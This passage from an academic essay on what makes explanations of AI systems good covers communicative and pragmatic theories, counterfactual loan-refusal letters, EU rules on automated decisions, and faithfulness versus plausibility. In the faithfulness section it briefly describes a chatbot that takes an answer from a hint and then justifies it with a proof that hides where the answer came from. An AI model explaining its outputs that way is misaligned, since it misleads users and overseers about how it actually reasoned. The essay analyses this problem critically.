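Harding and colleagues extend the theory by adding a listener rather than further conditions. The listener has asked why E happened. He has prior probabilities for the situations he considers possible, and he has to make a decision whose reward depends on which situation is actual. The speaker knows the actual situation and chooses what to say. The sentence "E because A" is true in a situation if A is an actual cause of E there.

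A literal listener takes the sentence at face value. He discards the situations in which it is false, leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. The speaker works out what he would do after each sentence she could utter, and picks the sentence that leads him to the highest reward in the actual situation, minus a cost for sentences that are long or hard to follow. A pragmatic listener knows that she chooses this way, so he asks in which situations she would have said what she said. If s is a situation and m the sentence, his new probability for s is proportional to

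prior probability of s × probability that the speaker says m in s.

How good an explanation is then depends on how much it helps this second listener:

goodness = his expected reward after the explanation − his expected reward without it,

where both rewards are those he would get in the actual situation.

In one of their examples Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he wonders whether Charlie would have been cross about the lateness alone. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice. He plans to apologise for being late and has to decide whether to bring up the birthday as well. The rewards are these:

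| Bob's apology | Lateness alone made Charlie cross | It took the lateness and the birthday |
|---|---|---|
| For the lateness only | 1 | −1 |
| For both | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Bob thinks the two situations are equally likely. Without an explanation, he can do no better than guess, and his expected reward is 0. In fact, the lateness alone was responsible.

1. "Because you were late" is true in both situations. A literal Bob would learn nothing from it and would still toss his coin, for an expected reward of 0.
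2. "Because you forgot his birthday" is true only in the second situation. A literal Bob would apologise for both, which earns 1 there and −1 in the first situation.
3. Alice would therefore mention the birthday in the second situation and the lateness in the first.
4. She says "because you were late". A pragmatic Bob reasons that she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, concludes that it didn't, and apologises only for being late. His reward is 1, so the goodness of her explanation is 1 − 0 = 1.

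If Alice had wrongly blamed the birthday, Bob would have apologised for both and earned −1, which is worse than if she had explained nothing. Her actual answer cites something Bob already knew was a cause, so it fails Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition. It also can't raise the probability that Charlie is cross, because Bob knew that he had been late and had forgotten the birthday, and those facts were enough to make Charlie cross in both of the situations Bob was considering. Her answer instead changed Bob's view of what Charlie's mood depended on.

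Listeners also draw conclusions from how general an explanation is. A pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it's scarlet" is true, but a listener who wants to buy more targets will infer that only scarlet ones work, since otherwise the speaker would have said "red". Similarly, if an engineer tells the programmer that the chatbot went wrong because she named a parameter `max`, she may rename it `upper`, which also causes the error. Telling her that the parameter names suggest a range would lead her to choose something like `multiplier` instead.

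Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to decide. Harding and colleagues then suppose that he wants to be able to change the outcome in similar cases, and they rate each cause by how often changing it would do so. Suppose that one house in ten has a thatched roof and the weather is dry 60 per cent of the time. If a fire requires both thatch and dry weather, changing the roof changes the outcome whenever the weather is dry (probability 0.6), while changing the weather does so only if the house is thatched (0.1), so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing the roof changes the outcome only when the weather is wet (0.4), while changing the weather does so whenever the roof isn't thatched (0.9), so she should mention the dry weather. Experiments cited by Harding and colleagues found that people do select causes this way, mentioning the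 unusual cause when the outcome requires both and the usual one when either is enough.

The account has gaps that matter for AI systems. The listener it describes is unsure how the variables relate but already has all of them in mind. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered. For example, a programmer may never have suspected that a parameter's name could affect a model's arithmetic. The measure also leaves out learning that doesn't change a decision. In another of their examples, Bob, who also has a thatched roof, hears why the neighbouring house burned down. If he gives equal weight to the causal structures they list and always picks the action with the best expected reward, he will replace the roof under their payoffs with or without an explanation, so learning that thatch causes fires has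 a goodness of 0.

### Finding the faulty assumption

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, apply a theory of this kind to machine learning. They say that someone who asks for an explanation has a "conundrum". Her beliefs did not lead her to expect the program's output, so some belief must change, but she doesn't know which. In their example, a bank rejects a loan application from a woman who earns €50,000 a year and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000. The answer suggests that her mistake was to assume her salary was high enough.

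Such counterfactuals are short, but a program with hundreds of inputs has a great many of them, and Asher and colleagues use the conundrum to choose among them. If the explainee's understanding was incomplete because she thought only certain features counted, the explanation must include a change to some other feature that would by itself have reversed the decision. If she was mistaken about the features she considered, it must include a change to those features.

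The rule determines which of several true counterfactuals to give. The applicant who earns 40 and owes 50 would have got her loan with an income of 46, or with debts of 40. If she had assumed that the bank looks only at salaries, she needs to be told about the debts. Being told only about income would leave her assumption in place, and she may well get her raise, borrow another 20 for a car and be surprised by a second refusal. An applicant who knew that debts count, but thought an income of 40 was enough to offset hers, needs to be told about income.

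A counterfactual can resolve the conundrum and still mislead. Asher and colleagues imagine that the woman with €50,000 would also have got the loan if she had been a man with the same salary. The statement about €100,000 would still be true, and the bank could give it to hide the bias. They therefore also require an explanation to be fair, which means it must reveal any prejudicial factor that affected the decision.

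The requirement of fairness depends on how the program works, regardless of what the explainee believes. But to resolve the explainee's conundrum, the explainer has to know or guess what the explainee assumes. Mary could do this for her housemates because she lived with them. A bank that sends the same letter to everyone it refuses doesn't know what each person assumes, so the best single letter may be one that corrects the most common mistake.

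### What the audience fills in

People also make assumptions that no explainer gave them. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues' *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) calls an explanation successful if it leaves its recipient with a coherent mental model of the AI system that the system's further behaviour doesn't contradict. This standard covers more than the single output that puzzled the recipient.

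Psychological research into how people explain behaviour can be applied to a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the car's camera made the software misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h. The car drove at 50, hit a bump it couldn't detect and left the road. People sort the explanation of such an event into parts. The software's reading of the limit as 50 is an internal representation. The sign and the debris are causes of that representation, while the bump is an external cause because it affected the crash but not what the software registered. People understand each part by contrasting it with an alternative, such as a clean camera.

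Jacovi and colleagues examined four common types of explanation method and argued that each leaves out at least one of these parts, so the explainee may guess at what is missing. For example, when a program labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, a feature attribution might highlight "Mexican". This gives a cause but doesn't show how the program interpreted the word. Two readers may guess differently, and at least one may predict the program's behaviour wrongly. One may think that it responds to nationalities and expect a positive label for "Best Indian I've ever had!" The other may think that it responds to kinds of food and expect a positive label for "Best fish I've ever had!"

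Other methods report what a model represents but not what caused the representation. For example, a method that looks for human concepts in a model's internal states might report that an image classifier detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat. Almost anyone would assume that the cat's whiskers caused the detection. If blades of grass caused it instead, the classifier may also detect whiskers in pictures of lawns.

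A third family of methods shows the user training examples that influenced an output. Suppose a classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, and the method returns a picture of a tiger. The user will look for what the cat and the tiger have in common. If the classifier wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore and the method returns the same picture, she may look for how the lion and the tiger differ, and perhaps decide that the stripes matter.

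Jacovi and colleagues invented these cases to show what could go wrong and did not measure how often people guess wrongly, but some experiments suggest that the risk is real. Their paper cites a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer-science students and laypeople attributed human-like thinking to AI systems based on explanations, most strongly when the explanations were in ordinary language. Shahvisi cites research on generic statements, such as "ducks lay eggs", which give no proportion. People will accept a generic statement when as few as 10 per cent of a group have the property, but on hearing one they may infer that nearly all do. "The model reads parameter names instead of code" is also a generic statement, and a programmer may take it to cover nearly all the code she shows the model.

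The communication-first account suggests another reason why audiences misunderstand explanations. Bob could infer something from Alice's silence about the birthday because she had chosen her words with his apology in mind. Attribution software computes its numbers by a fixed rule that doesn't account for what a reader will conclude from an omission. Someone who reads the output as she would read Alice's answer will draw conclusions that nobody has vouched for. The loan applicant does this if she takes "debt: 0" to mean that her debts didn't matter.

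Jacovi and colleagues recommend that the explainer spell out the whole story, including the contrast, and that the explainee be able to try further cases for herself. They regard a contradiction as a normal step in explaining. The programmer who renames `max` to `upper` and gets the same error has learned that her first idea was too narrow, and she can revise it and try again. They say society or regulators should decide how long an explainee should keep trying cases before she trusts her picture of the model.

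### Asking why about what one expected

Shahvisi, Gärdenfors, and Asher and colleagues all give surprise a central place, but people also ask for explanations of things they fully expected. Children, for example, ask why the sun comes up. A tester who has watched the chatbot misstate the same range 26 times out of 30 is not surprised when it does so again, but she may want an explanation more than anyone.

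Asher and colleagues hold that nothing is left to explain in such cases. In their view, someone whose beliefs already predicted the refusal has an answer to "why did the bank refuse me?" before she asks. She may wonder whether her beliefs matched the bank's reasons, but they count that as a different question that isn't a why-question. This is hard to accept, because an applicant might expect a refusal only because the bank refused her sister and two of her friends. She predicted the outcome correctly without any idea of what it depended on, so when she asks why the bank refused her, she is asking an ordinary why-question.

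We can sometimes keep the link between explanation and surprise by changing what is being explained. The tester expected this particular error, but she may still be surprised that a capable model fails so regularly at simple arithmetic, and an explanation could remove that surprise. This won't work for the child and the sunrise, because the child is as familiar with the pattern as with any single sunrise.

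It is better to keep the requirement that an explanation revise the audience's assumptions and drop the requirement of surprise. The tester gives the next error a probability of about 0.87 both before and after she hears about the parameter names, so by Gärdenfors's measure nothing has changed. But her estimate of how likely the error would be if the parameters had neutral names does change. Before the explanation, she would probably have said that neutral names made no difference and given 0.87 again. Now she gives about 0.03. She has revised her view of what the error depends on, just as Bob did when he learned that the birthday hadn't mattered.

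Shahvisi's wording is consistent with this, since she says that an explanation may draw someone's attention to information they had but did not think relevant. Páez says that an explanation relieves the condition of having a brute fact, which is a fact unconnected to the rest of what one believes. Such a fact can be surprising or as familiar as the sunrise.

An explanation that only confirms a suspicion can still change the audience's assumptions, because beliefs come in degrees. An applicant who expected to be turned down and was 60% sure that her debts were the reason may become nearly certain when she reads the bank's letter. If she had already been certain, and right, the bank would have had nothing to explain. She might still ask for the reason, as an examiner would, to check whether the bank gives the right answer.

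## What the audience needs the explanation for

An examiner who asks why a bank refused an applicant wants to check the bank, while the applicant may want to know what to do before she applies again. One answer can correct the same mistaken assumption in both of them but be useful to only one. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, therefore judge an explanation by what it enables its audience to do.

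Like Achinstein, they start from explaining as something a speaker does, and they take its function to be bringing the audience to understand something. They tie understanding closely to the ability to draw inferences. A person may have learned from a textbook that the hard disk stores programs and that overheating damages components. If she can't conclude from this that her computer stopped because the disk broke, or that she should look for whatever made it overheat, we would hesitate to say that she understands computers.

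Which inferences matter depends on the purpose under discussion. When Mo says that he understands his fridge, he may only mean that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks and he says that he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, he has repairs in mind. Nyrup and Robinson turn this into a definition, which amounts to the following:

An explainer can explain something to an audience to the extent that they can give the audience the information it needs to draw the relevant inferences about it. The purposes at issue in the conversation determine which inferences are relevant.

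P may be a single prediction or a whole system. Under this definition, the question of whether a model is explainable is incomplete without an audience and a purpose.

The purposes that count are those of the people discussing the explanation, who may not be its audience. Whether Mo is right about Jill depends on whether she can repair the fridge, not on whether she wants to. Similarly, a regulator can criticise a refusal letter because applicants can't use it to contest the decision, even if no applicant has thought of contesting it. That criticism is harder to make if one starts from what the audience wants to know.

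### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether people with a disorder of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within twelve months. Researchers developed the model using data from patients at a military hospital in Beijing, and it was right in 88 per cent of validation cases, some of which came from a hospital in another city. A prediction of no recovery could lead to the withdrawal of life support.

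The model's developers called it interpretable. It is a weighted sum of only nine features, which describe the patient's history and the activity of known brain areas. Earlier studies had linked some of those areas to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson ask what doctors and scientists could do with the nine weights.

Neuroscientists who want to build on the study can see which correlations the model relies on and compare them with other findings, so the model is highly explainable for this purpose.

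A doctor deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital is in a worse position. If the patients there differ from those in Beijing and she can't test the model on them first, she has to judge whether the same correlations will hold. One of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain areas, and researchers have found that childhood poverty, long-term meditation, depression and antidepressants all affect it. If any of these is more common among the new patients, the predictions might fail. Neuroscientists can't yet say whether they would, so she can't find out by studying the model's weights.

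Doctors who already use the model have to combine its predictions with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is also associated with recovery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doctor starts from even odds, a favourable prediction is four times as likely for patients who recover as for those who don't, and a positive blood test is three times as likely. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given the outcome, the odds after both are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. But if the enzyme is only a by-product of the brain activity that the model already measures, the test adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The doctor therefore needs to know where in the body the enzyme comes from, and no description of the model contains that information.

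A simple rule can be useless for the same reason. In another of their examples, a program predicts congestion at a junction from camera images, using the rule that activity in one group of pixels makes congestion more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic planner. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, she can work out why the rule works and whether it will still work during roadworks. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the pixels show but can't see how it relates to the junction.

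### Being able to use a system

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI". He is responding to the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who hold that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. They would explain in Hempel's style why a neural network put an image in a certain class, by listing the input and the weights of all the network's nodes and deducing the output from them. Páez doubts that anyone could give a true account of this kind, and he thinks the proposal misrepresents what people want from XAI. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt and others, he describes understanding in terms of a person's success in using the system.

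De Regt's own test was for scientific theories. Roughly, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise what typically follows from it without doing the exact calculation. A loan officer who understands the bank's score in this way can see at once that a raise of $1,000 won't make up for $2,000 of new debt, and would be surprised if the program scored an applicant as though it did.

However, people can use a system successfully without understanding it. If the formula is right about 95 applicants in 100, an officer who simply follows it will have an excellent record and may understand nothing. Her ignorance would show in the other five cases, or if the bank began lending to medical students, who have large debts but will probably earn enough to repay them. A test that judges understanding by how well people use the system therefore has to include cases where following it blindly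 goes wrong.

### Explaining as conversation

An explainer still has to find out what her audience needs. In everyday life she usually knows the person or can ask, and people have firm expectations about how such exchanges go. The philosopher Paul Grice described some of these expectations as four maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), say as much as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). The psychologist Denis Hilton applied the maxims to causal explanation. On his account, the explainer has to find the causes of an event and then choose the one that fills the gap in this listener's knowledge.

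Miller's survey describes an experiment that fits Hilton's account. Participants read a report about George, who had assaulted someone in a fight at school, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly knew about George's character, and others about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to mention whatever their partner didn't know, so their explanations of the same event varied with the partner.

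Suppose now that the loan applicant, who earns $40,000 and owes $50,000, writes to the bank. She mentions her steady salary and asks why she didn't get the loan. The bank replies:

"We refused your application because your score did not reach the required level."

The reply is true, clear and on the subject, but it breaks the maxim of quantity, because she could have guessed as much from the refusal. A better reply would be:

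"You scored 5 and needed 8. Your income added 20 points, and your debts of $50,000 took off 15. On the same income, you would have qualified with debts of $40,000 or less."

The bank could also break the maxim by saying too much, such as by enclosing sixty pages on how it validated the formula. People expect a letter to mention what is relevant, so she may take the last sentence to mean that only her debts could make a difference. The bank could correct this by adding that an income of $46,000 would also have been enough.

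Even to write the better letter, the bank has to guess in advance what she needs. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists who study explaining as a social practice think that explainer and explainee construct the explanation together. The explainer looks for signs of how much the other person has understood and adjusts the help accordingly. The explainee steers the exchange by asking questions, objecting or looking puzzled. On this view, nobody can fully settle beforehand what needs explaining, because people discover the gaps in their knowledge as they talk.

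If the applicant could talk to a clerk, for example, the clerk might begin with her debts of $50,000, and she might answer that she paid off a $12,000 car loan in March. Neither would have known at the start that the bank's records were the problem. With debts of $38,000 she would score 20 − 11.4 = 8.6 and qualify, so the question is now why the bank still has the old figure.

Software can allow for some of this. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes formal dialogue schemes in which the person receiving an explanation can question it and argue against the decision itself. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) criticises the "spoon feeding" of explanations because people try to make sense of a system for themselves whatever material they receive. It advises developers to supply information that helps people do this.

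Nyrup has since moved in this direction. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) treat explanation as interaction, whereas the 2022 definition had an explainer passing information to an audience. They draw on AI literacy research and on Activity Theory, which studies what people do in terms of their goals, tools and the community they work in. Their cases are a feature attribution, an interface design and a set of classroom activities about AI. They still judge an explanation partly by its faithfulness, but also by whether it fits the participants' goals, tools and situation.

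The medical cases already gave some reason for the change. In a hospital that used a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, two nurses learned to monitor the program and translate its outputs into actions for the specialists. They were good at this partly because they had experience of working with the program, which nobody could have taught them as a list of facts. The clinicians wanted to know what data the program used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same.

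Interaction also has drawbacks. In *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) gave explanations of an AI system to newcomers to AI, in eight focus groups and in interviews with twelve individuals. The groups could pool what they knew, but they relied heavily on social dynamics. People on their own could concentrate better but missed the discussion. This kind of study can't show which setting leaves people understanding more, but it suggests that a group's final view may depend partly on who was in the group.

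### What the refused applicant may want

In 2018 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. They said such a person may want to understand the decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time. They thought counterfactuals could help with all three, and that organisations could provide them without disclosing how a model works. The loan case suggests that the three purposes need different counterfactuals, and sometimes other things as well.

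If the applicant wants to understand the refusal, she needs to know that debts count and roughly how much. She may also ask why they count so much. The bank could answer that it fitted the formula to its past loans, and that borrowers with large debts had more often failed to repay. She can't act on this before she next applies, but it explains the weight of 0.3.

A loan applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal needs to find something wrong with it. The bank may have used false data, made a mistake in applying its own rule, or used a rule that the law forbids. Suppose its records show that she owes $50,000 because they omit $12,000 she repaid in March. If the bank writes, "You would have qualified if your debts had been $10,000 lower," she has no reason to suspect an error. If it writes, "You would have qualified with debts of $40,000 or less," she will notice that she does qualify,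 since she owes $38,000. Both explanations are true of the bank's records and describe the same change to the same input, but only the second contains a figure she can compare with her own bank statements.

Discrimination is harder to detect from a single letter, because a true statement about the applicant's finances can hide a bias. In Asher and colleagues' example, a woman who was refused a loan would have got it if she had been a man. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge this limit. To argue that the bank treats a group unfairly, the applicant needs information about other applicants, which no counterfactual about her own case provides.

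If she wants to change the outcome, she needs a change she can make in the time she has, and some assurance that it will work. The clerk's statement that she needs debts of $40,000 or less describes the present formula. If the bank raises the weight on debt to 0.4 while she is repaying the $10,000, she will score 20 − 16 = 4, which is further from approval than before, and she will have to reduce her debts to $30,000. A promise to apply the same formula for a year would help her much more than a true statement about last month's decision.

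An explanation that is ideal for one of these purposes can distract from another. A list of steps towards approval encourages the applicant to treat the decision as correct. If it was wrong, she would be repaying debts to satisfy a rule that the bank should not have applied or did not apply properly.

### A right to an intelligible explanation

In EU law, one right to an explanation is closely tied to contesting a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case that began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on a credit agency's automated assessment that she was not creditworthy.

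The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The information also seemed to be wrong, since the score the agency disclosed showed very good credit standing. A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency should disclose. An expert drew up a minimum list: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

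Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to solely automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU Court held that the main purpose of this right is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. They therefore have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

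The Court also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that, for profiling of this kind, telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use that term.

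The bank's formula has only two terms and is much simpler than the complex formula the Court had in mind. But a letter containing only the formula would still leave out the figures the bank had for the applicant and the score she needed. The better letter above includes both.

The expert's list and the Court's standard serve different purposes. With the list, CK or someone she hired could recalculate the score and compare it with other people's. An intelligible summary would help her see what to object to, but she would have to trust that it described what the agency did. The Court requires the explanation to cover the procedure "actually applied", which forbids a false summary but doesn't give her a way to recognise one. Officials may do some of the checking. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), an organisation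 that believes the information includes a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a loan officer is involved. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the Court read that condition broadly, so that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may still fall outside the right if an officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

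The EU AI Act's *Article 86* is broader in this respect. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems, whether or not a person made the final decision. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that judge people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The loan officer would have to explain how much the score counted and what else she considered, though the article doesn't expressly require her to explain how the score works.

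It is less clear when lenders must comply. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that it kept this general date but postponed particular obligations. The main postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August. But the article depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules for that category are in the postponed chapter. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those that govern access to essential services, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A bank might argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

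### Whether quality becomes a matter of taste

If a purpose decides what counts as a good explanation, it seems anyone can defend a bad one by finding a purpose it serves. Nyrup and Robinson face this objection in a version of Kitcher and Salmon's astrology example. The relatives of a coma patient ask why a program predicts that he won't recover. Suppose they believe in astrology and the explanation's only purpose is to let them tell a coherent story about his illness, true or not. An account of the position of the stars would then be a good explanation.

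Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but think it harmless. A length of 18 centimetres is big for an insect and small for a human being, but that doesn't make size a matter of taste. Similarly, an explanation may be good for one purpose and useless for another. Most conversations about a patient aim at some degree of truth, and an astrological explanation fails in those conversations. If someone says that a comforting story is all the relatives need, we can reply that giving them nothing else would be paternalistic, and perhaps manipulative. The dispute is then about how to treat the relatives, and Nyrup and Robinson see an advantage in having that dispute openly.

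Once an explanation's purpose is fixed, whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark* uses decision theory to show that when we know what task an explanation should help with, we can ask whether it gives the person information that improves her choice. Suppose our applicant can afford either to repay $10,000 or to take a course that would raise her income by $4,000. Repaying would bring her to 8 points, while the course would bring her only to 7. If the letter says only "we considered your income and your debts", she has to guess, with an even chance of approval if she picks at random. The letter with the figures lets her choose correctly, so it is better for this task even if she finds the shorter one more pleasant to read.

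The objection has more force against the choice of purpose, because Nyrup and Robinson's definition gives no reason to prefer a demanding purpose to a modest one. If a bank claimed that its letters exist to make customers feel fairly treated, they could answer that only information that improves the audience's ability to make inferences can be explanatory, and a feeling is not an inference. But the bank could instead choose a modest purpose that does involve an inference, such as working out which department to call, and a telephone number would be enough for that. The reason to require more has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the GDPR's right to contest a decision.

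In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) hoped to define a good explanation in terms of its audience without making quality subjective. He worried that if the goal were only to make cancer doctors trust a program's diagnoses, hypnotising them would count as explaining. He proposed that an explanation is good to the extent that the audience understands that "x because y". For him, this understanding requires that the audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, that the explanation's content is reasonably accurate, and that the right answers are not due to luck.

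In one of his examples, also about a loan, a Black applicant whose mortgage application failed accuses the bank of discrimination. The bank submits equally qualified fake applications from five white and five Black applicants, and the program accepts all five white applicants but only two of the Black applicants. The bank then discovers that the program had learned to connect African American names with poorer postal areas, and poverty with lower repayment, and explains this to the applicant. To test the explanation, someone asks him whether he would have been more likely or less likely to get the mortgage if his name had sounded more like a white person's. The explanation is good only if he confidently answers "more likely".

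The test has the advantage of not depending on whether the applicant liked the explanation. But with two options he would be right half the time by guessing, so Kim asks for several questions or variations of the same one. Five independent questions would reduce the chance of guessing them all correctly to 1 in 32. This applicant, however, had suspected discrimination from the beginning and would have given the right answer before the bank explained anything. His score therefore shows that he understands, but not that he understands because of the explanation. Testing that would require comparing his answers before and after it.

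The answer key also needs care. In another of Kim's examples, a program labels a red bird a cardinal because the bird lacks the black wings of a similar species, the scarlet tanager. The question is what would change if the bird had black wings. Kim marks only "less likely to be a cardinal" as correct, but another option, "more likely to be a scarlet tanager", follows from the explanation just as well.

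Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field, much as scientists agreed on 0.05 as a threshold for statistical significance, but he grants that the minimum can't be set without a context. The questions also depend on the context, since they have to be relevant. For an applicant who wants the loan next year, "what if you owed $40,000?" is a good question, and the letter with the figures prepares her to answer it. If she wants to contest the refusal, she may first need to know what figure the bank had for her debts. Kim's test consists of what-if questions, so it wouldn't check whether she knows that figure.

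## Whether a successful explanation must be true

Kim counts an explanation as good only if its content is reasonably accurate, whereas in Achinstein's terms an explanation can be good without being correct. Shahvisi gives the example of telling a child whose mince pie is gone that Santa ate it, which satisfies the child but is false. She also gives examples of correct explanations that don't help their audience. "The initial conditions of the universe" is correct but useless, and telling a layperson that grass is green because of the electrons in chlorophyll is correct but might only satisfy a chemist. She thinks explainers should aim for explanations that are both good and correct, but this leaves open whether a good but incorrect explanation has succeeded.

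If an explanation succeeds by making a fact expectable, then telling a child that Santa ate her pie works quite well, even though her father ate it. The empty plate surprised her, but she would have expected it if she had already believed in a visitor who eats pies. The false belief misleads her later, when she leaves a pie out in January, confident that Santa only visits at Christmas, and her father eats that one too.

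### Faithfulness and plausibility

In explainable AI, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Training a program on human-written explanations can make its explanations plausible without making them faithful. The program learns to write the reason a person might give for an output, but this training doesn't guarantee that the reason matches what the model did.

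An explanation can be faithful without being correct, and plausible without being good. It is correct if what it says is true, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. When a bank's records are out of date, "We refused you because you owe $50,000" is faithful to the scoring program but false about the applicant. An explanation can also be correct but unfaithful. If a chatbot took its answer from a hint in the user's message and then defended it with a flawless proof, every line of the proof would be true, but the proof would not show where the answer came from.

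A convincing explanation is not always a good one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several reasons people use explanations: to improve their own understanding, to check whether the explainer's understanding is right, to correct someone else's, to assign blame, or to justify and persuade. Only the last of these is about convincing people. The paper therefore treats plausibility as a goal an explainer may have, not as a property of the explanation. A bank's letter could convince a rejected applicant that the bank treated her fairly but not help her when she reapplies.

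People can usually tell whether an explanation convinces them, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they can't judge whether it is faithful to how the model works, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help people with a task without being faithful. In their example, a program highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to its output, but the highlights have nothing to do with what the program relied on. They fall on random content words when the output is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. If the program gets 80 of 100 texts right, a user who accepts those 80 and works out the other 20 herself will do better than the program as long as she gets any of the 20 right.

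This example is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by what they enable people to do. Nyrup and Robinson could reply that the highlights work like a warning light, from which the user can learn that something is wrong but not why. A user who tried to change the output by replacing a highlighted word would soon find that she had learned little about the program.

How, then, do researchers test for faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

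- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the explanation is itself a small program, such as a short decision tree, researchers can therefore count how often its outputs agree with the model's.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes a great deal after a trivial edit to the input, while the output stays put, is therefore suspect.
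- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Researchers can therefore delete the words that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. A bank could replace its formula with a table listing the decision for every combination of income and debt. Everyone would get the same decision as before, but "your debts took off 15 points" would be faithful only to the formula, since looking up an entry involves no points. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the assumption about independent contributions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary from one task or model to another, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

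### The argument from simplification

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model. Because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is blunter in a passage that Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, where she writes, "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the model computes, she says, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

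Together with a demand for truth, this leads to an uncomfortable conclusion:

1. An explanation simple enough to grasp is false of a complex model somewhere.
2. A successful explanation must be true.
3. So no graspable explanation of a complex model succeeds.

A counting argument supports the first step. Suppose a bank knows ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of applicant, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of choosing which kinds to approve. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are only 64¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ texts of a hundred symbols, so almost none of the possible lending policies can be described exactly in a text that short. A particular model could still be an exception, because a huge neural network might happen to have learned exactly the bank's two-term formula. But it would be rash to expect this of a model trained on messy data.

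### Leaving things out

One way to resist the argument is to deny that simple explanations have to be false, since an explanation can leave out a great deal without containing a falsehood. "You would have qualified with debts of $40,000" can be exactly true however complicated the program is. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe a doctor who gives a patient an incomplete account of her illness, perhaps because the patient knows little biology or because the missing details would worry her needlessly. The doctor can do this without telling her anything false.

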